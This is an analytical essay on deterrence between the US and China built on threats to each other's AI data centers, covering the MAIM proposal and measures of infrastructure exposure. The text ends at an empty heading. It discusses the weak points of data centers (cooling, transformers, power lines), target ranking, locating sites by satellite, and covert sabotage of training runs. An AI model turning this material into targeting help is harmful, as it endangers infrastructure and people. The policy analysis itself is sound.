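# Unequal vulnerability of rival AI infrastructures and its effect on deterrence

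## Deterrence, AI compute and the idea of mutual sabotage

Advanced AI systems depend on specialized chips, data centers and power supplies, all of which an enemy can attack. The chips and data centers together make up a state's AI compute. A state's exposure to a rival is the share of that compute the rival could disable, and for how long. The exposure gap is the difference between two rivals' exposure to each other. It matters for deterrence because a threat to wreck a rival's data centers works differently when the rival cannot respond in kind. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Both have nuclear weapons, and both depend on the region around Taiwan, an island that China claims and that produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Data centers have already been attacked in war, when Iran struck American ones in the Gulf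 states in March 2026.

### From the chip to the power plant

An AI data center is a very large building full of racks of computer hardware. Accelerators, chips designed to carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once, do most of the computing. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Each accelerator sits beside stacks of fast memory, and cables and switches link the racks so that thousands of chips can share one calculation. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so pumps push liquid past the chips to carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. If the cooling stops, the chips have to stop soon afterwards. Power arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, transformers step the voltage down, and batteries and generators cover interruptions. The largest sites need about a gigawatt, roughly what one big nuclear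 reactor produces.

Training a model means adjusting the billions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. A large training run synchronizes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a fault in one part can stall the whole run. Developers therefore save copies of the weights regularly. After a fault or an attack, they can resume from the last good copy if they still have chips to run it on.

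Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires less coordination among chips than training does. An operator can copy the file containing the model's weights to many sites, where each group of chips answers its own requests, so losing one site reduces capacity but leaves the others working. An attack on training delays a country's next model, while an attack on inference reduces the use it gets from the models it has. The distinction between training and inference has blurred, however. Much current training consists of letting a model attempt tasks, grading the attempts and adjusting the weights, and a good part of the chips' work in that process is running the model.

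A data center depends on a long supply chain. Nvidia and other firms design the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory. Other companies assemble the servers and ship them to data centers, which need transmission lines, power plants and, if the plants burn gas, pipelines. How soon an attack affects a data center depends on which part of this chain it hits. Destroying a chip factory doesn't affect a data center that is already running, but leaves it short of new and replacement chips over the following months and years. Destroying a power plant can stop work at once while leaving the chips intact, whereas a missile that hits the data hall destroys the chips themselves.

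### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging someone from taking an unwanted action. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) describes two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a state stations enough troops on its border to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, such as severe economic sanctions in response to the invasion. According to Mazarr, most classic studies rate denial as the more reliable of the two. An invader can see the troops in its path, but may doubt that the defender will carry out a punishment that is also risky for the defender. Mazarr also warns that forces deployed to deter can persuade the other side that an attack is coming.

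With AI compute, these terms apply in two directions, and discussions often shift between them. A state may want to deter attacks on its own data centers. Denial then means hardening the sites, or making them harder to damage, through construction, burial, spare equipment or active defense, and punishment means threatening to retaliate. On punishment, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, recommends that the United States publicly commit to responses such as sanctions if anyone attacks American AI infrastructure or steals model weights, while keeping the detailed plans largely classified. A state may also want to deter a rival's AI project. Attacking the rival's data centers is then itself the means of denial, because it makes the project fail.

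Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even if war looks possible. Missile submarines provided some of this stability during the Cold War. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could count on finding and sinking all of the other's submarines, so neither could count on a first strike to prevent retaliation.

A preemptive strike is an attack by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack. *Striking First*, a RAND study (Mueller et al., 2006), treats Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetype. A preventive strike comes earlier, when the attacker expects the balance to worsen and prefers to fight now, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. Both kinds of strike depend on two judgments: how much better off the attacker would be for going first, and how certain it is that the enemy would otherwise attack. Leaders seldom find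 both high. Even when striking first offers a real military advantage, they may decide against it, as Israel did with Egypt in October 1973 because of the likely political damage. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually does not accept preventive ones.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the best-known attempt to base a theory of deterrence on attacks against AI compute. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

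The argument for deterrence through mutual sabotage starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that reached it alone might come to dominate every rival, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals have strong reasons to prevent either outcome, and they can, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Each power therefore has to expect that others will cripple any bid for dominance before it succeeds, which should discourage it from trying.

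*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, gives the fullest case that sabotage is easy. It points out that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather use to stay ahead.

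The proposed sabotage follows an escalation ladder. It begins with spying and covert tampering, such as degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse. Open cyberattacks come next, for example against cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes or bombing raids on data centers follow, and the top rung is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The ladder gives the target chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure of the gentler methods try them first. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the top rung changes the kind of deterrence from denial, which means wrecking the project, to punishment, which means wrecking something else the rival values.

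Hendrycks and his co-authors also advise states to build data centers away from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to grow into a war. More contentiously, they advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works differently from MAD. MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before the rival's project is finished, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. By the stricter usage in *Striking First* it is prevention, because a country that is training a model is not about to launch an attack. The original proposal also uses the term "preventive sabotage". "Preemption" fits only if one also accepts Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that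 pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

### How likely is it to work?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three premises and assigned a probability to each. For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

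- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything comparable: about 70%.
- If so, China will act to prevent it, and its attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months: about 60%.
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 25%. This is Delaney's personal estimate, and small changes to the inputs alter it considerably. Assigning 80% to each premise would yield 51%, while 50% for each would yield 12.5%. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more, but the second premise already includes a six-month delay. On those definitions, the first two premises alone put the chance of such a delay at 42%, and the third determines whether Washington then stops racing. The premises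 are also interdependent. As Delaney notes, Beijing is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to retaliate hard.

Delaney's reasons are more useful than the numbers. On the first premise, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon a rival has, and a rival that keeps some of its warheads has not lost everything. On the second premise, China may never feel desperate enough to attack if it believes it can follow closely behind or steal the leading model. The third premise depends largely on where the chips are. AI compute is currently very centralized and so relatively easy to destroy, but American developers might carry on in underground sites or spread a training run over many locations.

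MIRI offers a different test, a checklist of conditions from general deterrence theory. A red line here is the point at which the deterring state will respond.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
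6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits in the first place.

MAIM's main problems are where to draw the red line and whether the threat is credible. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a missile launch is a single, obvious event, whereas AI progress comes in increments, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs does AI research without human help. But companies are approaching that point gradually, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the work AI coding agents now do in AI engineering may be its early stage. A rival would also have to detect from outside that the line was being crossed, which *Superintelligence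 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues is harder than the proposal assumes. The threat's credibility is also in doubt. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear retaliation for sabotage that might fail. MIRI expects that sabotage would only slow a project, and a delay is a weak deterrent against a state that hopes for world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines also deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. This comparison supports their case less than they suppose, because an attack that blacks out a country is a single obvious act, unlike the gradual automation of research.

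### When only one side is easy to hurt

MAIM assumes that the two powers' projects are about equally easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep them "visible and vulnerable to each other". MIRI treats the United States and China as deterring each other, and excludes cases without that symmetry. Delaney instead simplifies to one saboteur and one target, and gives little attention to what the target could do to the saboteur's data centers.

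Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A could disable 80% of state B's AI compute for a year, while B could disable only 20% of A's for a month. B's threat of sabotage would hardly restrain A's AI project. To deter A, B would have to threaten something else that A values, and A might well doubt that B would follow through. A, by contrast, could threaten B's project from the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and expect little damage to its own compute in return.

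Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. If only A's projects are resistant, only B has to choose between firing missiles and letting A go ahead.

A may be tempted to strike, since it would come out of an exchange with most of its compute intact. B may also see this coming and harden its sites, spread its compute over more of them, hide it, or strike early itself. Neither response is certain. B's missiles and warheads are not in its data centers, so B can still retaliate after losing most of its AI compute, unlike a state that has lost its nuclear forces to a first strike.

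A percentage also does not capture everything a state has at stake. Russia has a weak AI industry, so an enemy that destroyed all of its AI compute would destroy rather little. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a state in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

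## What makes AI infrastructure exposed

Six factors determine how exposed a country's AI compute is to a rival that wants to disable it: how visible it is, whether the rival can reach it, how strong its defenses are, how concentrated it is, how much it depends on outside inputs such as electricity, and how long its owner would need to restore what was lost (reconstitution). Concentration matters because the rival has to destroy enough of the compute to make a difference, and reconstitution time matters because the damage has to last.

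Military planners rank targets in much the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) adapts one of their methods to look for weak points in the American food supply. Analysts score each target from one to ten on attributes such as accessibility, recognizability and recovery time. Before scoring anything, they have to specify the attacker and the type of attack, because a disgruntled employee and an international terrorist group have different abilities and goals. Assessments of data centers need the same first step, because a short-range drone, an intercontinental missile and a piece of malware can each reach a different set of sites. A country's level of exposure therefore depends on the rival and the means of attack.

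### The parts of exposure

The more concentrated AI infrastructure is, the more an attacker gains from each successful attack. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Data Centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Counting sites can understate concentration, however. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers meant to keep a fault in one from spreading to the others. Iran's strikes in March 2026 damaged several zones in Bahrain at once, which exposed the limits of this kind of backup, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Separating data centers helps contain a fire, which usually starts in one building, but an enemy can target all the buildings.

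Reach depends partly on geography. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that the United States and China keep most of their data centers at home, which gives some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. That protection comes partly from distance, which limits the weapons that can reach the data centers, and partly from fear of how a nuclear power would respond. Only distance lowers exposure as defined here. Fear of retaliation affects whether a rival would attack, which a theory of deterrence is supposed to explain.

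Defenses, too, work against some attacks and not others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that could protect AI models from the most capable states, using strict internal partitions and "data diodes", devices that let information flow in only one direction. These measures would make it much harder to steal or tamper with a model, but they would not stop a missile. That would take air defenses, which do not protect against theft or tampering.

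Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they need visible equipment to get rid of their heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers identify them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. The researchers get further details from permits and company statements. By December 2026 Epoch's data covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. Epoch relies mostly on public sources, so intelligence services can presumably find more.

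Smaller sites are much easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A country would need about a hundred sites of that size to match one gigawatt campus. An underwater data center could conceal more chips, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that one would take so much extra time and money that it makes sense only for an owner who cares mainly about secrecy.

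An attacker can know where a data center is without knowing what runs inside it. AI companies rent much of their compute, and Epoch often can't tell who uses a given site or how much of it they use. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to stop a particular training run, though it hardly matters to one who wants to destroy as much compute as possible.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can also take a large cluster offline through its cooling systems, transformers or generators. The supply of other inputs matters over months or years. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) finds weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment for data centers, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns about copper, transformer steel and the optical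 components that carry data.

An attacker's best target depends on which input is scarce. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models AI power as the product of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, which take different amounts of time to expand. A country with plenty of chips can still run short of electricity or water. If it has chips in storage because it can't power them, destroying some of those chips does little immediate harm, while destroying a power plant reduces its working compute.

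Reconstitution can mean repairing a site, building a new one or moving the work elsewhere, and these take very different amounts of time. Six months after the Iranian strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But by then most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or surviving copies (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

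That kind of recovery requires spare machines. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that demand for AI compute exceeds supply, so a state that moves important work to surviving data centers will probably have to displace other work. New construction is slower. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for large sites to go from the start of construction to operation. Those figures are for peacetime, when suppliers are intact and construction sites are not under attack.

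### An illustration with two countries

Suppose that countries X and Y each have 100 units of compute. X has four sites with 20 units each and twenty sites with 1 unit each. Y has fifty sites with 2 units each.

Suppose an attacker makes ten attacks, at most one per site, and each has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Against X, the attacker would aim at the four large sites and six of the small ones. The average loss would be (4 × 20 × 0.5) + (6 × 1 × 0.5) = 43 units. Against Y, the average loss would be 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 units.

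| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sites an attacker must destroy to remove at least half the compute | 3 | 25 |
| Average loss from ten attacks, one per site | 43 units | 10 units |
| Time to repair | 12 months | 24 months |
| Average loss over time | 516 unit-months | 240 unit-months |

The last row multiplies the units lost by the months they stay out of action. X loses 4.3 times as many units as Y but only 2.15 times as many unit-months, so Y's slow repairs offset a good part of the benefit of dispersal. Y's loss would match X's if its repairs took about 52 months.

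The limit of one attack per site favors X. If the attacker could see after each attack whether it had failed, and could try again with the same odds, it would keep attacking the large sites until it had destroyed them all. X's average loss from ten attacks would then rise to about 76 units, while Y's would stay at 10.

The example also shows why adding up scores can mislead. The FDA's method totals the scores for each target. On its scales, one of X's large sites would get 5–6 for the share of output lost and 7–8 for recovery time, while one of Y's sites would get 3–4 and 9–10. Both total 12–14, although the expected losses differ greatly. The parts of exposure have to be multiplied instead, because a site that a rival cannot reach adds nothing to exposure to that rival, however visible and undefended it is.

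But units of compute aren't fully interchangeable, because a training run may need many of them in one place. Suppose a run needs 20 units together. X can run it at any of its large sites, while Y can't unless its engineers can link ten sites closely enough to work as one. If X keeps copies of the weights at all four large sites, it could resume the run if at least one survived, which has a 94% chance in the one-attack-per-site case. So X may be better placed to train its next model, even though Y loses less compute in the attack.

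### What exposure is not

A country can be behind in AI without its infrastructure being especially exposed to attack. Epoch AI projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory. This is strong evidence of China's lag in chips, but it doesn't indicate how easily an attacker could destroy the chips China has. A country with only a few thousand chips, all kept in a mountain tunnel, could be far behind but hardly exposed.

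The leader may even be the more exposed side. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) treats military capability and vulnerability as separate scales that often rise together. For example, digital upgrades to the SA-3 antiaircraft missile system raise its advertised chance of destroying a target from 50% to between 72% and 99%, but they also open its radar to network attacks that the analog version mostly resists. Schneider thought the technology of the time could not combine high capability with low vulnerability. The two also tend to rise together in AI compute, because training is easiest with many chips in one place, but a leader could still have many well-defended sites.

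Exposure also differs from economic dependence, which concerns how much a loss would hurt. If two countries each lost 40% of their compute, the one whose banks and hospitals ran on it would suffer more. The armed forces may suffer too, because the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry, according to FPRI. Schneider attributes the danger to the combination of heavy dependence on a capability and adversaries able to exploit its weaknesses.

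Dependence can also mean relying on foreign suppliers. Clancy and Naugle measure AI sovereignty partly as the share of a nation's total compute that it owns, and compare a nation without sovereignty to an air force that flies from borrowed airfields. But a country that owns all its compute is still exposed if it keeps that compute within range of a hostile neighbor's rockets. Another country that rents everything from a distant ally may be hardly exposed to that neighbor, though the ally could cut off its access. Brookings similarly distinguishes a host government's leverage, which works through political pressure, from a physical attack, which is direct and possibly irreversible, and which no agreement with the host can rule out.

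A strong military doesn't guarantee low exposure, because military force can't remove malware from a data center's cooling system. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, told a House subcommittee that the cyber and physical resilience of data centers deserves as much attention as the debate over building them.

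### Hard cases

The Modern War Institute article describes a proposed campus far inland, in rural Utah, with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Such a site would be highly concentrated and easy to see, but a country with only regional missiles would struggle to attack it without getting saboteurs or drones close. Russia or China could attack it much more easily because they have intercontinental missiles, and distance would not protect it from a cyberattack. The dedicated pipeline would make the campus less dependent on the public grid but would give an attacker another target.

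If a small data center beside a military base holds 1% of a country's compute, losing it adds at most one percentage point to the share lost. The base's air defenses may protect the data center, but the base may also draw missiles. An attack on the data center could look like an attack on the base, which might deter a cautious rival or turn a limited strike into a larger war. The location therefore affects whether a rival attacks, but it doesn't change how much compute is at risk. This matters in practice because RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranked Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, among the most promising places it assessed for large AI data centers.

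**Compute rented abroad** is hard to assign to one country. For deterrence, it makes most sense to count it toward the country whose developers use it, since they lose the use of it if it goes down, although the owner also loses an expensive building if the site is destroyed. American and Chinese firms have both invested heavily in data centers in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think Beijing might press it to deny American firms access. American compute there could therefore be vulnerable to Chinese pressure on Malaysia even if Chinese missiles would not threaten it in any realistic war. A rival that bombed a shared site might also destroy machines that its own companies were renting.

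**Many sites with one power line or chip supplier.** Suppose all fifty of Y's sites depend on a single power line and have no backup. Cutting the line would disable all 100 of Y's units, so one attempt with a 50% chance of success would disable 50 units on average, more than X loses to ten attacks. But if Y repairs the line in half a month, its average loss is 25 unit-months, far below the 240 from ten attacks on separate sites. Losing a shared chip supplier would slow Y's repairs. If a chip shortage stretched them from 24 months to 50, Y would lose 500 unit-months to the original ten attacks, almost as much as X's 516.

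## How exposed the United States and China are

### Shares of the world's compute

By most estimates, the United States hosts about three quarters of the world's AI compute and China between a tenth and a seventh. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), puts the 2025 shares at about 75% and 14%. These figures closely match Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which gives China 15% as of May 2025. Epoch compiled the dataset from reports of individual clusters and judged how likely each cluster was to exist as described. Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries, because Epoch publishes them without names or links and rounds the values to one significant figure.

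Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to work out where AI chips ended up. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. China's lower share doesn't necessarily mean it lost ground, since the two datasets count different things. Smuggling also distorts customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

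ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese users bought legally, smuggled in, made domestically or rented abroad. It gives the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak arithmetic speed.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
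| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips rest largely on company reports. For rented chips and those smuggled in 2025, ChinaTalk's analyst assumed ranges and drew random values from them 200,000 times. A single news story can shift the results. After reports that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly conspired to supply Chinese buyers with Nvidia chips worth $2.6 billion, the estimate for 2025 smuggling rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000, which is higher than ChinaTalk's. But a second ChinaTalk article, which worked backward from the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also arrived at about 2.8 million.

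According to ChinaTalk, the chips inside China are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, or 9% of a world total of 20 million. Including rented chips raises the share to 14%.

Chinese officials also publish totals, but these are hard to reconcile. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official figure of 788 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaFLOPS by the end of the year. If that figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. But it would mean that capacity doubled in six months, whereas the research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaFLOPS. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat verified Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the sector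 is opaque.

This uncertainty is too small to reverse the American lead, which also lets the United States absorb large losses. If an enemy destroyed four fifths of American compute, the remainder would be about 14% of today's world total, as much as ChinaTalk estimates China uses at home and abroad combined.

### The largest sites

The biggest American data centers are about ten times the size of the biggest that researchers have identified in China. The figures below come from Epoch AI's database and its pages on three Chinese sites, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Power here means the power available to the computer hardware.

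| Site | Location | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei | 32,000 | 169 | 190 |

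The three American sites in the table, together with Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute China uses.

As a share of national compute, however, the two countries may be about equally concentrated. The three American sites have 20% of the power capacity of the 99 sites in Epoch's database. If those 99 sites hold 46% of the world's compute, as Epoch estimates, and the United States has 72% of the world total, the three hold roughly 13% of American compute. The three Chinese sites also hold about 13% of the compute inside China, using ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips there as the total. Both figures are rough. The American figure depends on compute being proportional to power. The Chinese figure could be too low if there are larger sites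 that Epoch hasn't found, or too high if China's total has grown since ChinaTalk's count.

Counts of data centers can give a misleading picture of dispersal. Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, according to AFCEA's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge*. That count includes projects that may never open and doesn't weight sites by size, so it doesn't establish that China's system is more dispersed than the American one. Stanford HAI (2026) counts 5,427 data centers of every kind in the United States, many of which have little to do with AI. Computing capacity can also be unevenly distributed among sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, Chinese companies planned the 39 sites mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang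 and Qinghai, but expected to concentrate about 70% of the computing capacity.

Estimates for individual sites also go out of date quickly. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven American and Chinese sites for the AI sovereignty model described earlier. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports their figures for New Carlisle as about 471,000 high-end processors and 751 megawatts. These figures are close to Epoch AI's estimate of the site's compute in December 2025, but the site has since grown by about 75%.

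Both countries are building larger sites. The record for compute at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion campus to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 and projects that Ulanqab will triple to 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Unless smaller sites grow just as fast, an attacker will be able to destroy a larger share of either country's compute with each successful strike.

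The number of companies may matter more than the number of buildings in a cyberattack, because one company often manages many sites with the same software. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Phillips-Robins and his co-authors put Google's share at about a quarter. A flaw in one company's control software could expose more compute than any single campus contains.

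### Compute abroad

China appears to depend heavily on compute outside its borders. Chips it rents abroad make up 36% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute, and the largest share of them is in Southeast Asia. Much of the uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Epoch AI, a separate Johor campus, DayOne Nusajaya, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, more than twice as many as Ulanqab has now. Epoch does not name the campus's users.

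The United States could take some of this compute away from China without an attack by ordering American owners to stop serving Chinese customers, although ChinaTalk describes existing controls on remote access as "weak-to-nonexistent". How much China would lose depends on what it uses the rented machines for. ChinaTalk doubts that they are useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and Southeast Asia. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. The reader has a point about the delay, since a run entirely in Johor needs little communication with China while it is under way.

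American companies also have compute abroad. Oracle has a site in Batam, Indonesia, with about 84,000 H100-equivalents, and American companies have a growing presence in the Gulf. The share of American compute located abroad is hard to estimate because the ownership and location figures come from different datasets. China is much closer to the sites in Southeast Asia than to those in Texas, but it would have to attack Malaysia or Indonesia to destroy them.

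### What each side can see

American data centers are easier to study from public sources than Chinese ones. Companies must apply for air-quality permits for their backup generators, and Epoch AI has found blueprints, addresses, building counts and generator capacities in these applications. It also uses tax agreements, statements from contractors and posts by Elon Musk. It had six separate sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene.

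China discloses less about its sites than the United States does. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch's data were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the Ulanqab site. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which makes them harder to recognize in satellite images.

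Even a well-studied Chinese site can be hard to assess. In a table from mid-2026, Epoch AI put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but its later page on the site gives 32,000. The chip type probably explains much of the difference, because Epoch now believes the site uses Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia designed with reduced arithmetic speed to comply with American export rules. The lower figure understates the site's usefulness, since the H20 has fast memory and runs trained models well.

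Satellites narrow this difference in openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as an independent check on permits and company statements. At Horinger, Epoch AI followed the construction of each building from the day crews began clearing land. Its researchers took vapor above the cooling towers, blurred fan blades and parked cars as signs that buildings were running. They also found a local government notice about the completion of another building. American intelligence agencies, which have better satellites and secret sources, can probably learn much more.

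Chinese compute also uses more power. Ulanqab needs about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, and Zhangbei about six times as much. China therefore needs more electrical and cooling equipment for the same computing speed, which makes its compute harder to hide.

American openness probably gives China only a small advantage in finding targets to bomb, since neither country can hide its largest campuses from the other's satellites. Openness matters more for sabotage, because a saboteur needs to know which cable, transformer or cooling pump to damage and who works there, and American public records are more likely than Chinese ones to contain these details.

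### What each side can reach

The United States is much better able than China to attack its rival's home territory with conventional weapons. It has air bases in Japan and South Korea, long-range bombers, and ships and submarines that carry cruise missiles. The three Chinese sites in the table all lie west or northwest of Beijing, and the farthest, Horinger, is about 1,400 kilometers from American air bases in South Korea. An attack would still be very dangerous. Aircraft would have to get through Chinese air defenses, South Korea and Japan could refuse to let American forces use the bases, and China could strike those bases with missiles.

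China has no similar network of bases near the United States. Colossus 2, in Memphis, is about 11,000 kilometers from Beijing, and the other four of the five largest American sites are also far from the Pacific coast. Delaney lists conventional missile strikes among China's options but points to apparent limits on what its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles could do. China built both to carry nuclear warheads. If it fired one with a conventional warhead, American commanders could not reliably tell before it landed that it wasn't nuclear.

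China therefore has few ways to escalate beyond cyberattacks and covert sabotage without using weapons that the United States might mistake for a nuclear attack. Delaney suggests that China could secretly pay criminals inside the United States to cut data cables, sabotage power connections or bomb data centers. The United States would probably find it harder to recruit saboteurs in China, where the state watches its population closely and controls foreigners' movements.

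Each country could launch cyberattacks on the other. American sites are larger and more of their details are public, but China relies on American technology. By ChinaTalk's count, about half of the compute inside China consists of imported or smuggled chips, nearly all of them American-designed. AFCEA reports that Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project advise Washington to exploit China's dependence on foreign software. It is not publicly known whether American agencies could use this dependence to shut down Chinese data centers.

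### Which way the gap runs

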